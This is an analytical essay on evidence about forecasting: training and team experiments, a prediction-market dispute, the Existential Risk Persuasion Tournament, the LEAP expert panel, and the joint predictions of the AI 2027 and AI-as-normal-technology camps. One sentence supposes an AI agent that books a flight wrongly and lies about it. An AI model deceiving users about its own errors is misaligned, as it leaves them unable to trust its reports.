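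Training reduced the average size of forecasters' updates from 22 percentage points to 19. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that this reduction accounts for 29% of the effect of training on accuracy. But the project randomised who received training, not the size of their updates, so the estimate depends on assumptions about what else the training changed.

### Better arguments and better answers

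After the tournament, IARPA shifted its focus from probabilities to reasoning. In 2017 it launched CREATE, a programme that IARPA (2017) said was meant to help analysts understand the evidence and assumptions for and against their conclusions. Four teams built online platforms where groups could work through problems together.

One of them, SWARM, used a method called Contending Analyses, in which members of a group write rival analyses, review and refine them, and vote for the best (Hunt Lab, *The SWARM Platform*). In *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020), professional analysts wrote much better-reasoned reports on the platform than with their usual tools. The difference of 1.37 standard deviations was in the quality of reasoning, not in accuracy.

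A second platform, BARD, had groups draw a network of causes and effects and attach probabilities to the links. The software then calculated how the evidence changed the probabilities. For example, a wet lawn makes both rain and a sprinkler more likely, but learning that it rained should bring the probability of the sprinkler back down. People often forget that second adjustment. They also tend to count overlapping evidence twice, as ACH users did, and one of BARD's test problems targeted that mistake.

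*Individuals vs. BARD* (2020) reports an experiment that began with 256 people. Teams of six to nine using BARD beat individuals using ordinary office software by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations. Graders gave marks for correct probabilities as well as for explanations, so the result is partly evidence of accuracy. But the researchers chose problems that suited the method and supplied the probabilities needed to solve them. Because they compared teams with individuals, the experiment also can't show whether a team with a shared document would have done nearly as well.

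*User-centered design and experimentation to develop effective software for evidence-based reasoning* (2018), from a third project, suggests more modestly that a light structure works better than a rigid one. IARPA planned an independent test of all four platforms, but so many volunteers dropped out that the test ended early without usable data.

Another CREATE experiment tested whether better-justified answers are also more accurate. Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, collected 279 written explanations of answers to reasoning problems. Raters saw two explanations at a time and chose the one they thought better justified. When one answer was more accurate than the other, novices chose its explanation 62% of the time and experts 74%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

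Good reasoning and correct answers therefore go together, at least on problems such as syllogisms and estimating the number of sweets in a jar. The link is probably weaker for forecasts. Raters in this experiment saw the problem, and those who could solve it would naturally prefer an explanation that reached the right answer, but nobody rating an argument about AI in 2035 can check it that way. None of these CREATE experiments scored forecasts of future events, so it is still unknown whether the platforms' better-rated reasoning would improve forecasts.

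### A dispute over a prediction market

US intelligence agencies also ran a classified prediction market, in which analysts traded on the outcomes of events. In 2018, Stastny and Lehner compared it with ordinary intelligence reports and concluded that the market was more accurate. The reports mostly didn't give numerical probabilities, so five analysts who hadn't written them read each one and estimated the probability it implied. They gave their own forecast on the same question before reading the report, and later updated both numbers using newer information.

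Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, reanalysed the data:

| Source of the forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| The five analysts' own forecasts, before reading | 0.194 |
| What they thought the reports implied | 0.252 |
| Their own forecasts, after reading and updating | 0.150 |

The five analysts' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's, which makes it hard to credit the market's success to the wisdom of crowds. Those forecasts also correlated at 0.52 with the analysts' readings of the reports, so Mandel argues that the analysts had failed to put their own opinions aside. The study might therefore have measured those opinions more than what the reports said. The traders had other advantages, such as choosing their questions and getting feedback on their accuracy.

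Mandel's criticism is convincing, but it doesn't vindicate the reports, because if trained analysts can't reliably tell what probability a report implies, a policymaker probably can't either. Mandel proposes giving the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the usual way, some of whom would state numerical probabilities from the start.

### How many questions a fair test needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether forecasters do better with a disconfirmation practice than without it. They get both kinds of forecast on every question and subtract one Brier score from the other. The number of independent questions they need is

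$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Here $\delta$ is the improvement they hope to detect and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the differences between the paired scores. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of $\delta$ (its power).

For illustration, take an improvement of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.10:

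$$n = \left(\frac{2.80 \times 0.10}{0.01}\right)^2 = 784$$

With only 38 questions, the smallest improvement the same test could reliably detect is about $2.80 \times 0.10 / \sqrt{38} = 0.045$, which is more than the Good Judgment Project gained from training in any year. If a study of 38 questions finds no benefit, that is only weak evidence that there is none.

The illustrative standard deviation may be too low. Mandel's figures imply that the differences between the market's scores and the analysts' readings of the reports had a standard deviation of about 0.3. At that level, detecting an improvement of 0.01 would take about 7,100 questions. The study's 258 comparisons could reliably detect only differences of about 0.05 or more, and they covered just 99 separate questions.

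The Good Judgment Project could compare groups with only around 100 questions a year because each group had a hundred or more people. Averaging over many people smooths out individual quirks, so the difference between two groups varies less from question to question. It doesn't remove the luck of which questions are asked, which hurt the trained teams on a question about the South China Sea. The training results are reassuring mainly because the improvement appeared in four separate years with different questions.

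AI forecasters would also have trouble finding independent questions, since a single new model could settle a dozen questions about benchmarks at once.

### From geopolitics to AI

These experiments are the best evidence that a short course and a good team can improve forecasts, but they used short-term questions. The median question in Atanasov and colleagues' data was open for 81 days, and the longest in the first two years was open for 418 days. Forecasters saw their scores throughout the season and could learn from them. Someone predicting what AI will be like in the 2030s gets no such feedback on the main question.

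Atanasov and colleagues warn that their findings about small updates might not apply where a few events provide most of the information, as in clinical drug trials. The release of a much more capable AI model could be such an event, and a large revision might then be right.

Atanasov and colleagues point out that the tournament's mostly American volunteers had little emotional stake in questions such as who would lead Zimbabwe. Many people who forecast AI have built careers or reputations on a view of it. Practices that counter wishful thinking could therefore help these people more than they helped the volunteers, or these people might be better at resisting the practices.

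Looking up how often similar events had happened was the principle associated with the best scores. With transformative AI, forecasters first have to agree on what counts as similar, and the two sides of the 2023 project on AI risk did not.

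## How forecasters who argued about AI performed once questions were settled

The sceptics in the 2023 project on AI risk came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Tournament participants argued about threats to humanity from June to October 2022, and events have since settled the first of their questions.

### The tournament

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, although Hadshar and some other accounts swap the two numbers. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), and worked through four stages:

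1. Everyone made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions in teams with other superforecasters, and experts did the same with other experts.
3. The organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, who debated the questions and forecast again.
4. Participants could keep revising their forecasts until 31 October.

The organisers paid for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. Their recruitment post, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for explanations that would move other people's views "in the right direction", but nobody will know the right direction on questions about 2100 for decades. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the organisers therefore also tried rewarding people who could predict other participants' forecasts, in case that skill was an early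 sign of reliability.

Superforecasters and domain experts disagreed most about AI. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median domain expert gave it 3%. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude that neither group's arguments materially changed the other's views. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them soon. Consistent with this, people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

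The overestimates are good evidence that forecasters misjudged the other participants, but not that they misjudged anything else. The extreme forecasts are weaker evidence of misjudgment, because someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous in the 2050s would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the institute's announcement, one recalled forgetting the details while waiting more than a week for feedback. Another doubted that comment threads suited such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls. By the time superforecasters and experts met, they had been working for months and no longer had to post anything. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The later project with 22 participants fixed some of these problems, but the sceptics still barely changed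 their views.

Months of debate also did not make people's long-range forecasts consistent. In a survey after the tournament, which Hadshar summarises, the organisers asked for the probability of transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. The median among 78 superforecasters was 3.8%. When asked about growth of more than 15% by 2100, without any mention of AI, their median was 3%. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the second figure should have been at least as high. Among 23 domain experts, the medians were 15% and 5%. Perhaps the first wording made people think about AI and the second about the history of economic growth.

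### The first 38 outcomes

By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that came about:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
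| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI did better than both groups expected on all four questions, and the superforecasters were further off each time. Giving a low probability to one particular score isn't necessarily a mistake by itself, since many scores are possible.

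The experts gave the four results 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. The same advances in language models contributed to all four results, so they aren't independent, as they would need to be for us to multiply these likelihood ratios and get about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. The true ratio could be closer to that of a single question, which would be a reason to trust the experts somewhat more about AI but not to ignore the superforecasters.

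The experts' advantage disappeared when the institute scored all the questions together. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The questions about climate technology help explain why:

| Measure in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
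| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in a year (million tonnes) | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The specialists in AI and in climate technology both expected faster progress in their own field than the superforecasters did. This made the specialists more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture.

Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suited both algorithms. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median forecast beat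 the no-change algorithm and no evidence that it beat the trend algorithm.

Forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions had close to zero correlation with each of their estimates of long-term risks. Neither side can therefore claim to have the better forecasters, but this is a weak test. The tournament's original report found that the people most and least worried about AI had largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. If two groups make similar forecasts for 2024, the outcomes can't show which of them is right about 2100. The earlier calculation of sample sizes also suggests that 38 questions are too few to detect most modest differences in skill.

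Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. This is only weak evidence that the risks are low, because most participants thought extinction unlikely. A worried participant who assumed that others agreed would have predicted their forecasts badly, whether or not the worry was justified.

### Whether the argument helped

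Everyone in the tournament took part in the persuasion, so there was no comparison group that forecast the same questions without it. The participants' forecasts beat the public's, but that doesn't show that persuasion helped, because superforecasters and experts would presumably have beaten the public without any discussion.

The four stages allow a partial test of whether argument improved accuracy, because researchers can score the forecasts people made alone and compare them with the same people's final forecasts. The institute's summary compares groups of people but not stages. An improvement would still be hard to attribute to argument, because people also had four more months of news and research. Comparing the median of the first forecasts with the median of the last would help, since individual scores can improve just because people converge.

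On one question, reasonable-sounding objections seem to have made experts' forecasts less accurate. According to the tournament's full report, experts began with much higher forecasts than superforecasters for the cost of the most expensive AI training run, then lowered them after discussion. The superforecasters raised theirs by a smaller amount. Teams arguing for low costs, such as under $40 million in 2024, pointed out that costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years and that large companies were cutting budgets. In 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. The experts' initial forecasts were therefore probably closer to the truth than their revised ones, though this is only one question.

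The teams had also written down the counterevidence that later proved important. In the summaries that Hadshar quotes, one team admitted that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI", and another mentioned that machine learning had recently reached milestones faster than expected. These comments were about advanced AI rather than benchmark scores, and the forecasts might have been even lower without them. Still, writing down the right objection evidently didn't make people give it enough weight. Similarly, people in Koriat's experiment on written reasons were no less confident when their objections were strong.

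### A habit of expecting little change

The teams recognised that they were divided about AI timelines between members who extended the trend of the previous year or two and members who took what one team called "the long view", in which researchers had been making overoptimistic predictions about AI for about 75 years. By the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster put a 1% chance on the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirming by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Domain experts gave it 9%, though only five of them answered.

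The superforecasters plausibly made larger errors on benchmarks because they were used to expecting little change. That habit had served them well in geopolitical tournaments, where governments usually survive and wars usually don't start before a question closes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier contest, in which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. There too, superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margins, while Steinhardt and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated.

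Ignorance of AI could also have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because specialists made the same kind of mistake. *Language models surprised us* reports that progress in 2022 and 2023 surprised machine learning researchers as well as superforecasters.

A forecaster who tends to assume no change can apply that assumption to the rate of improvement instead of the current score. Suppose a model answers half the questions on a benchmark correctly, and models have been halving their error rate every year. Assuming that the score won't change gives a forecast of 50% two years from now. Assuming that the rate of improvement won't change gives 87.5%. Both forecasts rely on the past, but only the second allows for a fast trend. The climate questions show the danger of going further and expecting a technology's progress to speed up because its specialists are enthusiastic.

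### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute now tracks such forecasts through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Each month, it surveys computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. They explain their forecasts in writing but don't have to debate one another. Events have already overtaken some of the panel's forecasts, or come close:

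| Question | Date of survey | Median expert forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will be the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming? | November–December 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed |
| When will AI beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting? | Published February 2026 | 2030 | The institute reported parity in July 2026 |
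| How long a software task will AI complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026? | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

The surprises on programming and ForecastBench are slightly smaller than they look. The programming score comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which concludes that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader replied that the test had only 15 problems at the time. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 had therefore solved only two more problems than those models combined. But the experts had forecast the best score of a single model, and they didn't expect one to reach GPT-5.2's score until 2030.

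On ForecastBench, superforecasters were closer than experts, with a median forecast of 2028. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (Good Judgment, 2026) stresses that many of them expected an early AI win partly because of the test's design. The test compares new AI systems with a group of superforecasters from 2024, and many of its questions involve data on weather, sport or finance. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) disputes part of the institute's claim of parity. On questions that came with a prediction market's price, no forecaster, human or AI, reliably beat that price, so an AI might match superforecasters on those questions by doing little more than copying the market well.

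The rules for settling a question can also lower forecasts. In August and September 2025, the panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027 and 20% by 2030. Some people with low forecasts doubted that AI of the current kind could make deep conceptual breakthroughs. But according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), many also pointed out that the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, which they thought made both dates almost impossible to meet, however good AI became.

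### What the panel still expects

The forecast about software tasks comes from the panel's eighth survey (Wave 8), which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the record was 1.5 hours when the survey began. Before the survey ended, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In under three weeks, the record had risen by 84% of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

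Growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by 31 December 2026 would mean doubling about every 216 days. That is close to METR's long-run doubling time of 210 days for tasks that AI completes with 50% reliability, but much slower than the 135 days seen in 2025. At the faster rate, the record would have reached about 5.6 hours by the same date. The experts sensibly extrapolated the long-run trend, but they seem to have given too little weight to the recent acceleration.

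The experts' longer forecast is harder to defend. The median expert expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks, again with 80% reliability, by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 would require progress to slow to one doubling every two and a half to three years. Even the long-run trend would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. Some experts may have expected progress to slow or METR to run out of suitable tasks, but a forecast this far from the trend needs a strong reason.

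Superforecasters gave 2028 for the same milestone. Assuming artificial general intelligence arrives this century, their median date for it was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. In 2022 they had expected advanced AI much later than the experts did, so their caution can change.

Wave 8 also repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's impact by 2040. Panellists used a ten-point scale on which 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups roughly halved in nine months without any formal debate. This isn't directly comparable with the tournament's question about extinction, but it suggests that forecasters may change their minds more in response to events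 than to opponents' arguments. Some individual forecasts changed much more than the averages, with 15% of panellists raising theirs by more than a point and 11% lowering theirs by as much.

### Whether forecasters still underestimate progress

A separate survey gives some evidence of improvement. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast that year's AI progress, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* graded their forecasts. The starting scores below include results from OpenAI's o3 model where it had raised the record.

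| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the survey's median forecasts were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. Overall, the forecasts were much more accurate than the tournament's benchmark forecasts, but the respondents were predicting only one year ahead. They were also unusually likely to expect fast progress. Half thought machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would exist by 2030. The survey's accuracy may therefore be due more to who answered than to what forecasters in general have learned.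 Respondents with short timelines were no more accurate than those with longer ones.

Even these survey respondents badly underestimated AI companies' revenue. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure in the survey explains part of the error, but many respondents had also assumed revenue would double or triple, and Epoch AI calculates that it grew 4.8-fold. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did.

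Other forecasters have overestimated AI. The *AI 2027* scenario predicted faster progress in 2025 than its authors later measured, and the biosecurity forecasters described earlier expected language models to help novices in the laboratory far more than the models did.

LEAP's misses also need careful interpretation, because the first questions to be settled will tend to make forecasters look too cautious, even if their forecasts are well calibrated. When the question is whether AI will reach some level by a deadline, fast progress can settle it early, but slow progress leaves it open until the deadline. The benchmark forecasts for 2025 are better evidence of whether forecasters are too cautious, because everyone was graded at the end of the year, whatever had happened.

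Forecasters probably underestimate AI progress less than they did in 2022, at least in one-year forecasts of benchmarks with a visible trend. LEAP's experts still seem to underestimate what AI will be able to do several years ahead. Their forecast for eight-hour tasks is the clearest example, because it assumes a slowdown that had not begun when they made it.

This matters for their forecasts of risk too. In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). If those were the only two possibilities, an expert with these forecasts who gave rapid progress a 20% chance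 would put the overall risk at 3.6%, and one who gave it 50% would put it at 6%. Many of these experts say their view of the long run depends on the pace of AI progress to 2030, which was not true of most of the near-term questions in the 2022 tournament.

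## Joint statements and shared tests between rival views of AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited people who disagreed about AI and gave them questions to answer. Two of the best-known camps in the debate have tried to do similar work themselves, by writing down the predictions they share and looking for tests that could distinguish their views. One is the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The other is led by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, the same month.

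### Two accounts of what limits AI

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean minor. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that a more capable model affects society only through a long chain of causes. Companies have to turn the model into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each stage limits how fast change can happen, and a better model doesn't remove the limits at later stages. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernising it. In slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

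The AI Futures Project set out its disagreement in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expected that within two to ten years AI would enter a loop of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The loop would end with systems so capable that today's obstacles would no longer matter. The group accepted that some institutions would be slow to adopt AI, but it argued that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. The adopters that matter most in its scenario are AI companies, governments and the military, and AI companies face few barriers to using their own models.

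The two sides also disagree about whether there is a limit to how fast AI can learn. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly companies could collect experience on real roads. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. In its view, self-driving cars took so long because AI learned inefficiently from data, and that efficiency could improve.

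The AI Futures Project expects AI progress to be continuous but extremely fast, not the sudden jump that critics often say it predicts. Narayanan and Kapoor don't predict that AI's abilities will stop improving, though critics often attribute that view to them.

### A search for disagreement that failed

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on how far AI could automate AI research. Kapoor attended, as did Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. The three tried to find predictions about the near future on which the two camps strongly disagreed. To their surprise, they found none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which both camps rewrote until it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027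 & AI as Normal Technology*.

Five of its 11 points are mainly about what AI will do, and the other six concern safety and policy. For example, both camps thought that AI should not control critical systems and that governments should watch for a secret burst of AI progress. Events can test the shared predictions in a way that they can't test those recommendations.

| Shared expectation in November 2025 | Evidence by December 2026 | Current state |
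|---|---|---|
| By 2027 or 2028, AI could outscore the best humans on every benchmark in three leading companies' recent model reports | Benchmarks are saturating quickly, and their replacements are following | On course |
| At the end of 2029, AI might still be unreliable at tasks such as booking a flight | Agents have completed some messy real-world tasks but were still brittle at using screens in spring 2026 | Open |
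| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | The AI Futures Project has brought its forecast forward | Open, but probably no longer shared |
| In early 2029, AI will not be able to discover new science independently | People working with AI have proved major open conjectures in mathematics | Failed in mathematics, on an ordinary reading |

The prediction about benchmarks seems to be coming true. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) report in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that several popular benchmarks have needed successors within two years, and that the successors are already approaching their own limits. But the two camps wrote only that full saturation was "possible", and someone who thought it 5% likely could have signed that too. They also disagreed about what saturation would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that AI could beat people at a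 benchmark of software problems without being able to replace software engineers. The AI Futures Project treated some benchmarks as important evidence of how soon AI would automate AI research.

The prediction about everyday tasks is just as hard to get wrong. The two camps wrote that none of them would be "that surprised" if AI still couldn't book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website as reliably as a human travel agent by the end of 2029. An AI that books a thousand flights correctly but sends the next customer to London and lies about it would still fall short of that standard. A few impressive demonstrations therefore can't refute the prediction, and a few embarrassing failures add little support for it.

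The two camps defined "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well but faster and cheaper. The AI Futures Project agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and a year later the group expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The two camps therefore seem to have shared the forecast for less than a year, though it is not yet known whether the forecast is correct.

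### New science, three years early

The expectation about scientific discovery has fared worst. In September 2026, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that AI was solving major mathematical problems, even Millennium Prize Problems. In November, according to Bauschard (2026) in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's Claude model released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Within the same week, Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory, five hours apart. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, lists the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a broader conjecture, among recent AI results. Aaronson introduced Braverman's essay by advertising a survey on how a leading computer science conference should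 adapt to a "post-superhuman-theorem-prover world".

Defenders of the prediction could point to the word "independently", since a mathematician worked on the Riemann proof. People also still do much of the checking in everyday research. Idrissi (2026), a mathematician, wrote in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that the models he uses "still need considerable supervision". When one produces a promising argument, he asks two or three other models to find what is wrong with it, then reads it critically himself. Defenders could also say that mathematics isn't science, because it doesn't require experiments.

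These objections support the prediction only if it is read narrowly. Few people told in 2025 that AI would not independently discover new science by 2029 would have expected it to transform research mathematics in 2026. The dispute is partly due to the prediction's wording. To be usable, it needed to specify which fields counted, who could choose the problem and how much a person could contribute to the solution.

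People tend to trust a prediction more when opponents agree on it, which is reasonable if the opponents would make different mistakes. But both camps had seen the same models and benchmark results, so they could easily share a mistake. LEAP's experts were similarly cautious about the Millennium Prize Problems around the same time.

Writing a statement jointly also favours weak claims, because any participant can object to a sentence and the easiest way to satisfy them is to add "possible" or "probably". The statement is still a useful record of what opponents agree on, but their agreement doesn't make a forecast accurate.

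Even the failed prediction would have been informative if each side had given its own probability. Suppose the AI Futures Project had given AI a 30% chance of discovering new science by 2029, and Narayanan and Kapoor had given it 10%. Both would have thought a discovery unlikely, but it would have been three times as likely under the AI Futures Project's view. Without those numbers, readers can't tell how much the discovery should favour either side.

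### Evidence that fits both views

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes the CSET workshop in more detail. It concludes that new data may not resolve the dispute, because each side makes assumptions that let it treat contrary evidence as temporary. For example, when AI struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress can see a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expect fast progress can blame poor software tools and predict that AI will catch up once the tools improve.

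The two sides also interpret good news about AI differently. If AI automates a growing share of research tasks, one side expects this to speed up the automation of the rest. The other suspects that AI has taken over the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, and will soon reach much harder ones.

Both views can draw support from the same survey, which found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that this use accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise the low share of hours. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that the hours will rise anyway.

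A simple formula shows why early data on research speed has this problem. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer science, gives the overall speed-up when someone accelerates only part of a process:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Here $f$ is the share of the work that AI accelerates, and $s$ is how many times faster that share becomes. If AI makes half of AI research ten times faster, research as a whole goes 1.8 times faster. If the other half can't be automated, the overall speedup can never exceed 2. If AI later accelerates 99% of the work a hundredfold, the overall speedup reaches about 50.

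A 1.8-fold speed-up can precede either an explosion in AI progress or a limit to it, so the 1.7-fold speed-up that the AI Futures Project derived from METR's findings at Anthropic is compatible with both. It is good evidence that AI is already useful to researchers, but weaker evidence about how far the speed-up can go.

Workshop participants described two more possibilities. AI might automate most research, but the acceleration might still die out because the discoveries are too small to sustain it. Or people might keep finding new kinds of research work that AI can't yet do, so progress would be rapid but still depend heavily on people. A speed-up of 1.8 is also consistent with both of these possibilities.

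### What likelihood ratios near 1 can do

Suppose a reader gives the fast and slow views 50% each and treats them as the only possibilities. Ten independent benchmark results are due. Each has an 80% chance of being a new record under the fast view and 75% under the slow view. The likelihood ratio of the fast view to the slow view is therefore $0.80/0.75 \approx 1.07$ for a record and $0.20/0.25 = 0.8$ for a failure to set one.

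If the fast view is right, the most typical outcome is eight records and two failures:

$$\left(\frac{0.80}{0.75}\right)^{8} \times \left(\frac{0.20}{0.25}\right)^{2} \approx 1.07$$

The reader's confidence in the fast view rises from 50% to about 52%. At that rate, reaching 90% would take more than 300 independent results, and results on AI benchmarks are far from independent. Even ten records in a row would raise it only to 66%. Counting the eight records as wins for the fast view ignores that the slow view predicted nearly as many.

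Now suppose a question has a 60% chance of a yes under the fast view and a 20% chance under the slow view. A yes has a likelihood ratio of 3, and a no has a ratio of 0.5. Two independent yeses would raise the reader's confidence in the fast view from 50% to 90%. Even if the fast view is right, some answers will probably be noes, so reaching 90% would typically take about six such questions.

Supporters of a view must divide 100% between yes and no in advance, even if they would excuse either answer, so explanations invented afterwards can't change the result of this calculation. If they give yes a 60% chance, a no will count against them whenever the other side put the chance of a no above 40%.

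This is the best reply to Toner and colleagues' pessimism, and the workshop's participants broadly accepted it. Despite their doubts about interpreting new data, they agreed that better indicators would be highly valuable. They arranged the tasks in AI research on a ladder, from engineering up through running experiments and generating ideas to strategy and leadership. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. The two views are most likely to make different predictions about those rungs, since both expect AI to write code well.

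Measuring those rungs might give a warning too late, because AI could reach the top only shortly before it automates everything. As a partial solution, Toner and colleagues suggest watching how quickly AI climbs from one rung to the next. They also suggest tracking activity inside AI companies, such as how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed, and whether companies stop hiring engineers but keep hiring research scientists. If researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work as AI automates the old ones, that would be evidence that people will remain necessary. Much of this information is secret, and some of it, like hiring, would change only after the automation.

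A good test must also distinguish the direction of change from its speed. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the case for imminent superintelligence into claims about self-improvement, superintelligence and the transformation of society, and observes that each combines a direction with a speed. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis by an AI would support the direction. It would be much weaker evidence about how quickly hospitals, factories or governments will change, which is the main subject of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions.

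### Testing AI outside the laboratory

Kapoor, Narayanan and others started a project called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) to gather evidence that benchmarks don't provide. In its "open-world evaluations", researchers give an agent one long, messy real-world task, step in when it meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability they are testing, and study the record of what it did. Princeton University says the project plans to run a new experiment every one to two months.

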